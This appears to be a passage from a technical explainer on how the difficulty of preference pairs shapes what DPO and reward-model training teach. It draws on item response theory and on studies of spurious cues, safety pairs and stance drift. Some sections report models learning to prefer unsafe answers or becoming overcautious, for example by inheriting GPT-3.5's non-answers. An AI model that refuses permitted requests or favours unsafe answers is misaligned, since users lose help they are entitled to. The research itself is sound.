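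Label noise is the hardest variable to hold fixed, because people make more mistakes on close comparisons. The researchers could collect many votes on each pair, keep only pairs with a clear majority, and then flip the same small share of labels in all four sets. They would also need to match the lengths of the rejected responses and check that the easy pairs don't contain a surface cue that the hard ones lack. Every batch should contain equal numbers of pairs from each objective.

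One run of each combination wouldn't be enough. If results vary by about 4 points between runs, five runs of each would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Testing the models at several points in training would show whether an early lead for the easy pairs disappears, as it should if it comes only from the distance between the responses. The researchers should also repeat the design with more than one model size and more than one loss function, because larger reward models were less sensitive to the mixture in Bai and colleagues' experiments, and IPO reversed the balance that DPO had produced.

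## Do easy pairs teach the intended value or a surface cue?

Easy pairs can teach either one, depending on what makes them easy. If the chosen and rejected responses differ only in how careful they are, a model has to learn something about carefulness to tell them apart. If the chosen response also tends to open with an apology, the model can learn to favor the apology instead. The training loss falls quickly in both cases, so it doesn't show which one the model has learned. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a dataset whose rejected responses are all obviously bad "may teach coarse refusal or format preferences but not subtle truthfulness".

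### When style predicts the label better than the value does

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) divides the features of a response into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. The DPO margin adds up both kinds, so training can reduce the loss by changing the weight on either.

Suppose the careful response is the chosen one in every pair of a harmlessness set, so every label is correct. In 95 percent of pairs, the chosen response is also the one that opens with an apology. The model recognizes carefulness less reliably, so the response it represents as more careful is the chosen one in only 80 percent of pairs. If the two cues fail independently, the average gradient at the start of training has size 0.45 for the apology weight and 0.30 for the carefulness weight. The apology weight settles at log-odds of 2.94 and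 the carefulness weight at 1.39.

When the model compares a careful answer without an apology to a dangerous answer that opens with one, the careful answer's margin is 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, so the model gives the dangerous answer an 82 percent chance of being the better one. A stronger model that recognized carefulness in 99 percent of the pairs would give carefulness a weight of 4.60 and rate the careful answer higher. Whether the same pairs teach the value or the cue can therefore depend on how reliably the model recognizes carefulness.

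*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) draws on an analysis by Moya and colleagues, who found two ways for a spurious feature to gain weight. One is an average difference in style between chosen and rejected responses, which the model starts to learn with the first update. The other is a correlation between style and content across pairs. The method counters the average difference by using pairs that state the same fact in different styles and treating them as ties. According to the paper, this doesn't remove the effect of the correlation.

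### Safety pairs from different writers

Who wrote a response can also be a cue. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of general and safety data, then trained them with DPO on pairs built from 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. They compared three sources of responses. In the first, GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model in training wrote every rejected one. In the second, the model in training wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In the third, the reward model picked from a pool of responses by 11 models.

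They gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 5.

| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | Original human-labeled pairs | Best and worst from the pool | Best and worst of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 22 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 27 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
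| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66 | 35 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66 | 41 | 39 | 29 |

With 100 requests, a result near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so some of the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. The difference between GPT-4o's responses and the model's own is too large to be due to chance, and it appears in all six models.

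The pairs with GPT-4o's responses were also by far the easiest to fit. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while on the model's own pairs it declined slowly and stayed fairly high. Wang and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped much more on the model's own pairs. Across all the datasets and models, the safest results came from pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. When it could barely separate them, the two responses may have differed too little in safety, or the labels may have been inconsistent.

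General benchmarks did not reveal the failure on safety prompts. With pairs built in the same ways from UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five general tests varied by at most two points. Scores on individual tests varied more. On TruthfulQA, all six models scored 4 to 11 points higher after training on GPT-4o's responses than after training on pairs of their own responses. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 50 instead of 39 on that test, but 37 instead of 43 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Easy pairs from two different sources may have taught something useful on general prompts, even though the same method failed on safety prompts.

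Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial patterns. They looked for these patterns in a similar dataset, where the chosen responses came from the original human-labeled data and the rejected ones from the model. Before any changes to this dataset, 51 percent of answers got the worst rating. The share was 49 percent after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60 percent after they removed formatting debris such as stray speaker labels, and 53 percent after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these cues explains the failure, so their conclusion remains a hypothesis.

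Another explanation is that many of the labels may not have reflected a difference in safety. When GPT-4o's response is always chosen, the model's own response is rejected even if it is safe. Many of the rejected responses probably were safe, since the models had already been fine-tuned on safety data. A pair of safe responses has no value gap in safety, and Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of refusals can even make a model refuse less. Letting a reward model pick from the pool reduced the share of harmful answers from an average of 54 percent to 22 percent, compared with 14 percent for the model's own responses. But Wang and colleagues changed two things at once: the labels now depended on the quality of the response, and no single writer was always on the chosen side. Their results therefore don't show how much each change contributed.

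A comparison on general data suggests that the surface cue is which model wrote the response. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares pairs made by one fixed pair of models with pairs drawn from a large pool of models and labeled by an outside judge. The share of pairs that the trained models ranked correctly differed by about 27 percent between the two kinds of data, which would be unexpected if both taught the same preference. Training on data from the fixed pair also gave disappointing results. The paper argues mathematically that spurious features are more likely to appear when responses come from only a few pairs of models. This matters in practice because half of the DPO pairs for OLMo 3 are labeled based only on the size of the model that wrote each response.

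### When one response is easier to predict than the other

A model may also find one response in a pair much more predictable than the other. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how much the prompt helps a model predict a response:

$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, and $H(y \mid x)$ is the same uncertainty with the prompt. They call the difference mutual information and treat it as a sign of how well the model understands the response. For dangerous requests in PKU-SafeRLHF, the safe response tended to have higher mutual information. They suggest that models learn cautious responses more easily because unsafe ones are more varied.

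They then took 20,000 pairs from this dataset, whose harmlessness pairs had produced the wide margins in the sequential experiments, and split them in half by how much the two responses differed in mutual information. Two models trained with DPO reached wider margins on the half with larger differences but were safer after training on the half with smaller ones. For Mistral-7B, the advantage of training on the smaller differences was 1.28 percent on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 percent on XSTest, which also checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

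These differences are small enough that another training run might not reproduce them. The gap in mutual information also doesn't measure a difference in ratings, since a judge could give the same score to a predictable response and an unpredictable one. But the experiment is a second case in which the safety data that a model fit best didn't make it the safest.

Zhao and colleagues propose giving less weight to whichever response has the higher mutual information and more to the other. In the simplest version, a chosen response with three times the mutual information of the rejected one gets half its usual weight. They report that this reweighting improved Qwen-2-7B's safety on StrongReject by 8.01 percent.

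### What the responses in real datasets differ in

A preference dataset can teach a value only if its chosen and rejected responses differ in that value. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 samples from HH-RLHF into seven categories, such as "information seeking" and "justice and rights", and trained a classifier to label the rest. Each category made up almost the same share of the chosen responses as of the rejected ones. The classifier assigned 33.84 percent of the chosen and 33.71 percent of the rejected samples to "wisdom and knowledge", and 1.76 percent of each to "justice and rights".

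However, the classifier reads at most 128 tokens, including the user's prompt, which is the same for both responses. Categories such as "information seeking" also describe what the user wants more than the values expressed in the response. Obi and colleagues' method would therefore have missed many real differences. Totals can also match when the responses in individual pairs differ, if differences in opposite directions cancel out.

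In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) study how the two responses in each pair differ. They convert both responses to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) and subtract one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then represents each difference using about 4 of 32 features, and a language model describes each feature in words. The researchers estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. The features captured about two-thirds of what a trained reward model could predict about the labels.

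They analyzed seven datasets this way, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the features strongly affected which response people chose:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
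| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The sustainability result shows how a cue can look like a value. Three-quarters of the annotators for Community Alignment describe themselves as politically center or left, so they probably don't oppose sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators were rejecting irrelevant advice. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who ask about it. Similarly, the dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF could teach a model to sound confident when it should admit that it doesn't know.

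The way a developer generates responses also affects which preferences annotators can express. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with "diverse values", and these differed more in content. If both responses in every pair take the same position, even careful labeling can't show which position people prefer.

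A reward model trained on votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, learned to prefer unsafe answers because users often chose them over correct refusals. The model picked the right response on only 8.9 percent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25 percent. Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, and accuracy rose to 46.2 percent with no significant change elsewhere. Mixing LMArena with HH-RLHF, where annotators preferred refusals, would combine two clear but opposite preferences.

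### Pairs that differ in the position they take

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether preference pairs change the positions a model takes. Their 550 questions came from prompts written by people in 75 countries and covered 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. For each answer, GPT-4o assigned a probability to each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92 percent.

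Their main measure, drift magnitude, is the change in the average probability of a stance between two points in training:

$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Here $v_t(T)_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at step $t$. A change of 0.10 for support on immigration means the model's answers became 10 percentage points more likely to support immigration. A second measure, drift time, is the share of a training stage that passes before a stance's probability comes close to its highest or lowest point.

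Supervised fine-tuning came first and shifted the models quickly. Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised neutral answers on immigration by 0.38, and most of that increase came in the first 9 percent of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. The models had picked up the stances in the data, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

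The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO or SimPO. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't use a frozen copy of the starting model. It scores each response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred response above the rejected one by more than a set margin.

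Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting changes as minimal, which understates the shifts they report for PPO and SimPO. For UltraFeedback, they give figures on abortion, immigration and climate action. No stance changed by more than 0.13 with DPO, but PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27. Both increases are smaller than the shift from WildChat but larger than the 0.15 shift from Alpaca.

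The small value gap in both datasets helps explain why the changes weren't larger. In most pairs, the two responses differed mainly in wordiness, tone and style, so those pairs couldn't have taught a position on immigration, however easy or hard the comparison was.

The researchers therefore built a dataset with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once in support of a position and once against it. In one version of the dataset the supportive response is always the chosen one, and in the other the labels are reversed. For Llama-3-3B fine-tuned on WildChat, the stances on immigration changed as follows:

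| Chosen stance | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | PPO | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Support | DPO | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| Support | SimPO | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Oppose | PPO | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Oppose | DPO | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| Oppose | SimPO | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

The paper's main text labels the 0.46 a change in support, but the appendix lists it under opposition, which fits the chosen stance.

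Training on these pairs with DPO changed the model's answers to questions it hadn't trained on. One model wrote both responses in each pair, so the model in training couldn't rely on the writer's identity and had to learn something connected with the stance itself. A pair that is easy because of a wide value gap can therefore teach the value. The experiment doesn't show whether a position learned on one topic spreads to others, because the test questions covered the same topics as the training prompts.

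Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances the fine-tuned model already favors and only partly instills the others. The results for Qwen3-4B mostly fit this claim. On immigration, the model's support rose by 0.56 when support was the chosen stance, but its opposition rose by only 0.16 when opposition was chosen. The results for Llama-3-3B fit less well, because on 6 of the 11 topics opposition rose more when it was chosen than support did when support was chosen. On the death penalty, opposition rose by 0.81 and support by 0.30.

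Different learning rates also weaken the comparison between methods. The researchers attribute SimPO's smaller changes to its target margin, and they found that varying the target made little difference. But they trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as the one for SimPO and PPO, which could explain much of DPO's larger effect. They followed common settings for each method, so the results do reflect typical practice. PPO made larger changes when the penalty for moving away from the starting point was weaker. The appendix also reports PPO shifts of up to 0.54 for models fine-tuned on Alpaca, but it prints identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

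### How near-certain preferences unsettle other preferences

Even when easy pairs teach the right value, they can make a model's preferences between other responses unstable. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, start from the fact that a Bradley-Terry model can't set its preferences independently. For any three responses $i$, $j$ and $k$, the log-odds add up:

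$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} \;=\; \log\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} + \log\frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}$$

$p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$. If the dataset compares $i$ with $k$ and $k$ with $j$, the model's preference between $i$ and $j$ follows from those two comparisons.

Suppose a safety dataset compares a tactful refusal with a dangerous answer, and the tactful refusal wins 99 percent of the time. It also compares the dangerous answer with a blunt refusal, and the dangerous answer wins 2 percent of the time. No pair compares the two refusals. One training run learns the first preference as 98.01 percent and another as 99.99 percent, and both learn the second exactly. The two runs look equally accurate on the training data. But the first model rates the two refusals as equally good, while the second prefers the tactful one with a probability of 99.5 percent. (Xu and Kankanhalli use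 the same numbers and print 96 percent, but their formula gives 99.5.)

A change of two percentage points near certainty has such a large effect because it corresponds to a 5.3-point change in score. The model becomes this sensitive when two responses both beat a third almost every time, which is typical of safety data that compares different refusals with plainly dangerous answers. Perfectly consistent labels make this worse because they let the margins keep growing.

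Xu and Kankanhalli tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99 percent of the examples, and they varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100 percent. The data never compared the first with the third, but the trained model's preference between them jumped from near 0 to near 1 with fairly small changes in the data. Some jumps occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training. A language model trained with DPO also needn't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly when it writes answers.

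Developers can therefore either weaken very strong preferences to keep the others stable, or keep the strong ones and accept some instability. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that strong preferences may be worth the instability in a model meant only to suppress unsafe behavior in a narrow area, but less so in a general assistant. They also show that rankings of three or more responses are less sensitive than pairs, though they cost more to collect. Adding direct comparisons between the two refusals would address the cause of the instability.

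### If fine-tuning has already set the values

The difficulty of preference pairs may matter little if models acquire their values before preference training begins. The results on WildChat and Alpaca support this view, as does Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short research update from 2026. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text, applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and compared them with the released models. The SFT-only and released models scored similarly on unsafe answers, needless refusals, decisions in moral dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The researchers hadn't expected this, and they caution against extending it to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

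The later stages of Gemini's training changed these properties little, but that doesn't mean preference training can't change them. In the experiments on safety pairs, one fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3 gave the most harmful kind of answer to either 3 or 52 percent of requests after DPO, depending only on the pairs used. Training on pairs with opposing stances also changed what fine-tuned models said. Preference training seems to preserve values mainly when the chosen and rejected responses express the same ones.

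Fine-tuning data can also pass on the effects of earlier comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62 percent were neutral because the chatbot had in effect declined to answer. They trace these non-answers to GPT-3.5, which wrote the responses after OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons. If uneven difficulty had made GPT-3.5 too cautious, a model fine-tuned on its answers would inherit that caution without being trained on any preference pairs.

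Choosing the fine-tuning data carefully may not give a developer much control either. In a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, the same Google DeepMind team reports that removing examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits they examine include expressions of negative emotion and confusion about the date, which the fine-tuned Gemini has and other models lack.

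## What does test theory say about difficulty and discrimination?

Difficulty and discrimination are separate properties of a test question. Difficulty is the level of ability at which the question separates people, and discrimination is how sharply it separates them there. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and traits, estimate both with item response theory, a family of models used in tests such as the SAT and the international PISA survey. A wide gap between two responses can come from either property, which helps explain why easy pairs behave so differently across datasets.

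### A school test

Suppose a class takes an arithmetic test. Each pupil has an ability $\theta$, and each question, or "item", has a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. The Rasch model gives the chance of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a pupil and an item in place of the two responses. A pupil whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly.

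The Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally and differ only in difficulty, as the review *Modern psychometrics applied in rheumatology* explains. The two-parameter logistic model gives each item its own discrimination $a$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

With invented values, three items might behave like this:

| Item | $b$ | $a$ | Pupil at −1 | Pupil at +1 | Pupil at +3 |
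|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | 0 | 2 | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| A wordy problem about a train timetable | 0 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 82% |
| Long division | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

The multiplication and the timetable problem are equally difficult, because a pupil with ability 0 has an even chance of getting either one right. But a pupil at +1 is 76 percentage points more likely than a pupil at −1 to get the multiplication right, and only 24 points more likely to get the timetable problem right. Long division discriminates as strongly as the multiplication, but between pupils higher up the ability scale.

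### What a wide gap can mean

For a preference pair with true scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the two-parameter formula becomes $\sigma\big(a(r_1 - r_2)\big)$, where $a$ is one over the spread of the annotators' biases. It is therefore low when the annotators are erratic.

Suppose 95 percent of annotators prefer one response to another. The log-odds are 2.94, so a reward model without a discrimination parameter learns a gap of that size. The true difference in quality is 1.47 if the annotators' discrimination is 2, and 5.9 if it is 0.5.

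*Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar parameter, sensitivity, to model how teams choose between options with known rewards. In its worked example, five options have combined rewards between 1.5 and 2.5, and a team with a sensitivity of 2 picks the best option 44 percent of the time. With the same rewards, a sensitivity of 8 would raise this to 94 percent, and a sensitivity of zero would make all five options equally likely.

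Test theorists can estimate an item's discrimination because many pupils of different abilities answer it. A preference pair usually gets a single vote, which isn't enough to estimate its discrimination. At most, a developer can hope to estimate one discrimination value for a whole dataset or judge. Statisticians who study choice data call this value the scale.

### How much an answer reveals

Item response theory also measures how much an answer reveals about a pupil's ability. Let $y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer. The log-likelihood of the answer is $y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to ability is $a(y-p)$. The information in an item is the average square of that slope. Since $y - p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, this gives

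$$I(\theta) = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

An item with $a = 2$ gives 1.0 unit of information about a pupil with a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and 0.19 about a pupil with a 95 percent chance. An item with $a = 0.5$ gives at most about 0.06. Even for a pupil who almost always gets it right, the item with $a = 2$ is therefore about three times as informative as the other item at its best. The standard error of a pupil's estimated ability is approximately one over the square root of the total information from all the items. At best, twenty items with $a = 2$ give a standard error of 0.22, and twenty with $a = 0.5$ give 0.89.

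An item far below a pupil's ability is easy for them and gives little information about that ability. An item only slightly below their ability can also be easy if it discriminates strongly, and such an item can give a lot of information. If the gap between the pupil's ability and the item's difficulty stays fixed, raising the discrimination increases the information until the pupil's chance of success reaches about 92 percent. Beyond that, the information falls because the answer is too predictable.

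The same distinction applies to preference pairs in training. When a model's score is a weighted sum of features, the push from a pair is $\sigma(-m)\,\delta$, which has the same form as the slope $a(y-p)$ for a correct answer, with the feature difference $\delta$ in place of the discrimination. If two responses are three times as far apart on a feature, the pair carries nine times the information about that feature's weight while the model is still undecided. The harmlessness margin outpaced the helpfulness margin by the same factor in the earlier example.

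### Why sharp items count for more

The most likely ability for a pupil is the one at which the slopes for all the items add up to zero. Rearranging that condition gives

$$\sum_i a_i\,y_i = \sum_i a_i\,p_i(\theta)$$

The pupil's answers appear only on the left, each multiplied by its item's discrimination. The two-parameter model therefore gives more weight to items with higher discrimination, by design. In the Rasch model every $a_i$ is 1, so the number of correct answers determines the estimate.

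Suppose two pupils, Ana and Ben, take a test with only the multiplication and the timetable problem. Ana gets only the multiplication right, and Ben gets only the timetable problem right. The Rasch model estimates both pupils' ability at 0, but the two-parameter model estimates Ana's at 0.86 and Ben's at −0.86.

This makes sense when the only aim is to measure one ability as precisely as possible. There is no reason to give the timetable problem equal influence, because answers to it depend on much besides arithmetic. In preference training, though, a developer may want helpfulness to matter as much as harmlessness, however consistently annotators judge each.

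The gain in precision can also be small. *The Support for Economic Inequality Scale*, which presents a five-item questionnaire, compared weighting the answers by discrimination with weighting them equally. Equal weights lost only slightly more information, so the paper kept that simpler rule. Discrimination weights make more difference when some items discriminate much better than others.

### Two traits and one score

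A total score is hard to interpret when the items measure different things. *What Do You Think You Are Measuring?* gives the example of a questionnaire in which some items measure non-attachment and others self-knowledge. If people can have one without the other, we can't infer much about either from the total score.

Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2003), in *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests*, describe the usual model for two traits:

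$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + d)$$

In a two-trait model, an item has a discrimination for each trait, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $d$ determines how easy the item is overall. Strength in one trait can make up for weakness in the other. Each item measures one mixture of the traits best, and $\arctan(a_2/a_1)$ is the angle between that mixture and the first trait. *Graphical Representation of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Analyses* (Ackerman, 1996) gives the examples of an item with discriminations of 1.8 and 0.2, which lies at 6 degrees, and one with 0.4 and 0.6, which lies at 56 degrees.

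Now suppose a school test has ten calculations and ten word problems. Each calculation has a discrimination of 2.0 for arithmetic and 0.2 for reading, and each word problem has 0.2 for arithmetic and 0.5 for reading. The calculations lie at 6 degrees from pure arithmetic and the word problems at 68 degrees. The information about a mixture at angle $\alpha$ is

$$I(\alpha) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\big(a_{i1}\cos\alpha + a_{i2}\sin\alpha\big)^2$$

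If pupils have the same chance of success on every item, the mixture with the most information satisfies

$$\tan 2\alpha = \frac{2\sum a_{i1}a_{i2}}{\sum a_{i1}^2 - \sum a_{i2}^2} = \frac{10}{40.4 - 2.9}$$

The solution is about 7.5 degrees. When a two-parameter model with a single ability is fitted to this test, the estimated ability follows this mixture. Psychometricians call this mixture the reference composite, and the result goes back to work by M. M. Wang in 1986.

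At 7.5 degrees, the score is about 0.99 times arithmetic ability plus 0.13 times reading ability. Half of the items mainly measure reading, but an improvement in arithmetic raises the score nearly eight times as much as an equal improvement in reading. To weight the two abilities equally by adding word problems, the school would need about 189 of them.

Counting correct answers reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. When pupils have an even chance on every item, the direction of a simple count is the average of the discriminations, (1.1, 0.35), or about 18 degrees. Arithmetic then counts about three times as much as reading. Sharp items influence a simple count more because their answers depend more strongly on ability. The two-parameter model also multiplies those answers by their discrimination, so sharpness affects the score twice.

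Ackerman and colleagues warn that the composite can also change along the scale when items' difficulty is related to the trait they measure. If some pupils have a 95 percent chance on every calculation but a 50 percent chance on every word problem, the test measures them best at about 16 degrees. If their chance on the calculations is 99 percent, the angle rises to 51 degrees, so differences between the strongest pupils reflect reading more than arithmetic. Something similar happens in preference training, where easy pairs lose weight as the model learns them.

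It can be hard to tell whether a real test measures more than one trait. Ackerman and colleagues analyzed the answers of 6,000 ninth-grade students in Alberta to 35 mathematics questions. Two reviewers had judged that six of the questions also measured spatial ability. Those six differed from the rest in one statistical test (p = 0.004), but another method showed only a weak second trait. In the fitted model, the six questions lay at angles of 15 to 33 degrees from general mathematics, so even they mainly measured mathematics.

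*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar check to language models, testing how well a single ability accounts for the correlations between benchmark questions. Among six subjects, a single ability fit high school psychology best and abstract algebra worst.

Psychometricians have ways to avoid accidentally measuring a composite of traits. In *Unidimensional calibrations and interpretations of composite traits for multidimensional tests*, Leucht and Miller (1992) group items by the mixture of traits they measure best and fit a separate one-trait model to each group. On simulated data, this made the scores easier to interpret with almost no loss of fit.

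Chalmers, Falk and Reise (2026), in *A General Approach for Estimating Projective IRT Models*, first fit a model with all the traits and then average over the ones that aren't of interest. If an item has discrimination $a$ for the trait of interest and $a_n$ for an unrelated trait, and both traits have a standard deviation of 1, its discrimination after averaging is approximately

$$a^* = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,a_n^2}}$$

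With $a = 0.5$ and $a_n = 2$, the result is 0.32, so variation in the other trait makes the item appear to discriminate less. A helpfulness dataset could look noisy for the same reason if its responses also differ in something else the judges care about.

### A reward model trained on two objectives

A reward model that gives each response one number has the same problem as the single score on the school test. The responses correspond to the pupils, and harmlessness and helpfulness correspond to arithmetic and reading. For example, judgments in the harmlessness dataset might have a discrimination of 2.0 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, while those in the helpfulness dataset might have 0.2 for harmlessness and 0.5 for helpfulness.

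An ordinary reward model has no separate discrimination parameter for each dataset. If the datasets are the same size and the responses in each pair differ slightly and independently in both qualities, the model learns roughly the average of the two sets of discriminations. The direction of its score is therefore about 18 degrees from pure harmlessness, as it is for the simple count of correct answers.

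A developer might try to correct for the difference by fitting a separate discrimination for each dataset while keeping a single score for each response. This would move the score to 7.5 degrees, making harmlessness dominate it even more. The fit improves because the model can treat the helpfulness labels as noisy judgments of harmlessness. This correction would be right if both datasets measured the same quality, so a developer needs to know whether they do before adding the parameter.

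Unlike the school test, a reward model can apply different scoring criteria depending on the prompt, and Bai and colleagues suggested that their larger models did this. The composite then matters mainly for requests that could belong to either dataset.

### Choosing between equally attractive statements

Personality questionnaires often ask people to rate statements such as "I finish what I start", and a job applicant can agree with every statement that sounds good. A forced-choice questionnaire instead asks people which of two or more statements describes them best. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* that the options should be about equally desirable, so that people have less reason to distort their answers. If an applicant has to choose between "I finish what I start" and "I insult people", the choice reveals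 almost nothing about how diligent they are.

Simply counting the choices creates another problem. If a questionnaire has 30 pairs and awards a point for each choice, everyone gets 30 points in total. Someone who is both diligent and outgoing can't score higher on both traits than someone who is neither. Thurstonian item response models avoid this by giving each statement a hidden utility, which depends on the person's trait and the statement's discrimination. The choice depends on the difference between the two utilities. In a closely related model that Li and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing statement $i$ over statement $j$ is

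$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(a_i\theta_i - a_j\theta_j + c)$$

Here $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the person's levels on the two traits, and $c$ accounts for how popular the statements are in general. If both levels are 1, $a_i$ is 2, $a_j$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0, the person chooses statement $i$ 82 percent of the time. The choice mostly reflects the trait whose statement discriminates more, even though the person's levels on both traits are equal.

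Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether pairing statements of similar desirability reduces socially desirable responding in language models. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 personality statements from 1 to 9, then built 30 pairs of statements that measured different traits and differed in desirability by at most 0.18. Nine models then answered as 50 invented people with known personalities. The models were told to be honest in one condition and to make a good impression in the other. In each condition, they rated the 60 statements one at a time and also compared them in pairs.

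With single ratings, the instruction to make a good impression significantly shifted all five traits in all nine models. With matched pairs, only 4 of those 45 shifts were statistically significant. The pairs recovered the invented personalities less accurately, but in most cases the correlation with the true profile stayed above 0.5. Some of the lost accuracy may come from having half as many answers. The study didn't include unmatched pairs, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from matching and how much from comparing statements at all.

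Preference pairs are forced choices too, so the same reasoning suggests that a pair meant to teach honesty should contain two responses that are about equally fluent, polite and detailed but differ clearly in honesty. If the rejected response is worse in every way, the label doesn't show which difference mattered. Matched responses can still have a large value gap, since one can be plainly dishonest while sounding just as good as the other. Unlike a questionnaire, which uses known statements to learn about the person choosing, preference training uses the choices to learn what makes a response better.

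### Putting two tests on one scale

Scores from separate tests aren't comparable until someone links their scales. The two-parameter formula depends only on $a(\theta - b)$. If we double every ability $\theta$ and difficulty $b$, add 0.5 to each, and halve every discrimination $a$, all the probabilities stay the same. Each test's scale therefore has its own arbitrary zero point and unit.

Shared items allow results from two tests to be put on the same scale. Suppose two classes take different tests with three questions in common. The shared questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the first test's scale, and −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 on the second's. The second scale is then twice the first plus 0.5, so a pupil with an ability of 2.5 on the second scale has an ability of 1 on the first. Anchor pairs, which are comparisons included in more than one dataset, could link the scales of preference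 datasets in the same way.

Linking works only if the shared items measure the same trait in both groups. According to Strachan, Cho and colleagues (2021), most methods for linking tests across school grades rely heavily on measuring a single trait, but the skill a test measures may change from one grade to the next. Similarly, the annotators of two preference datasets might understand "helpful" differently.

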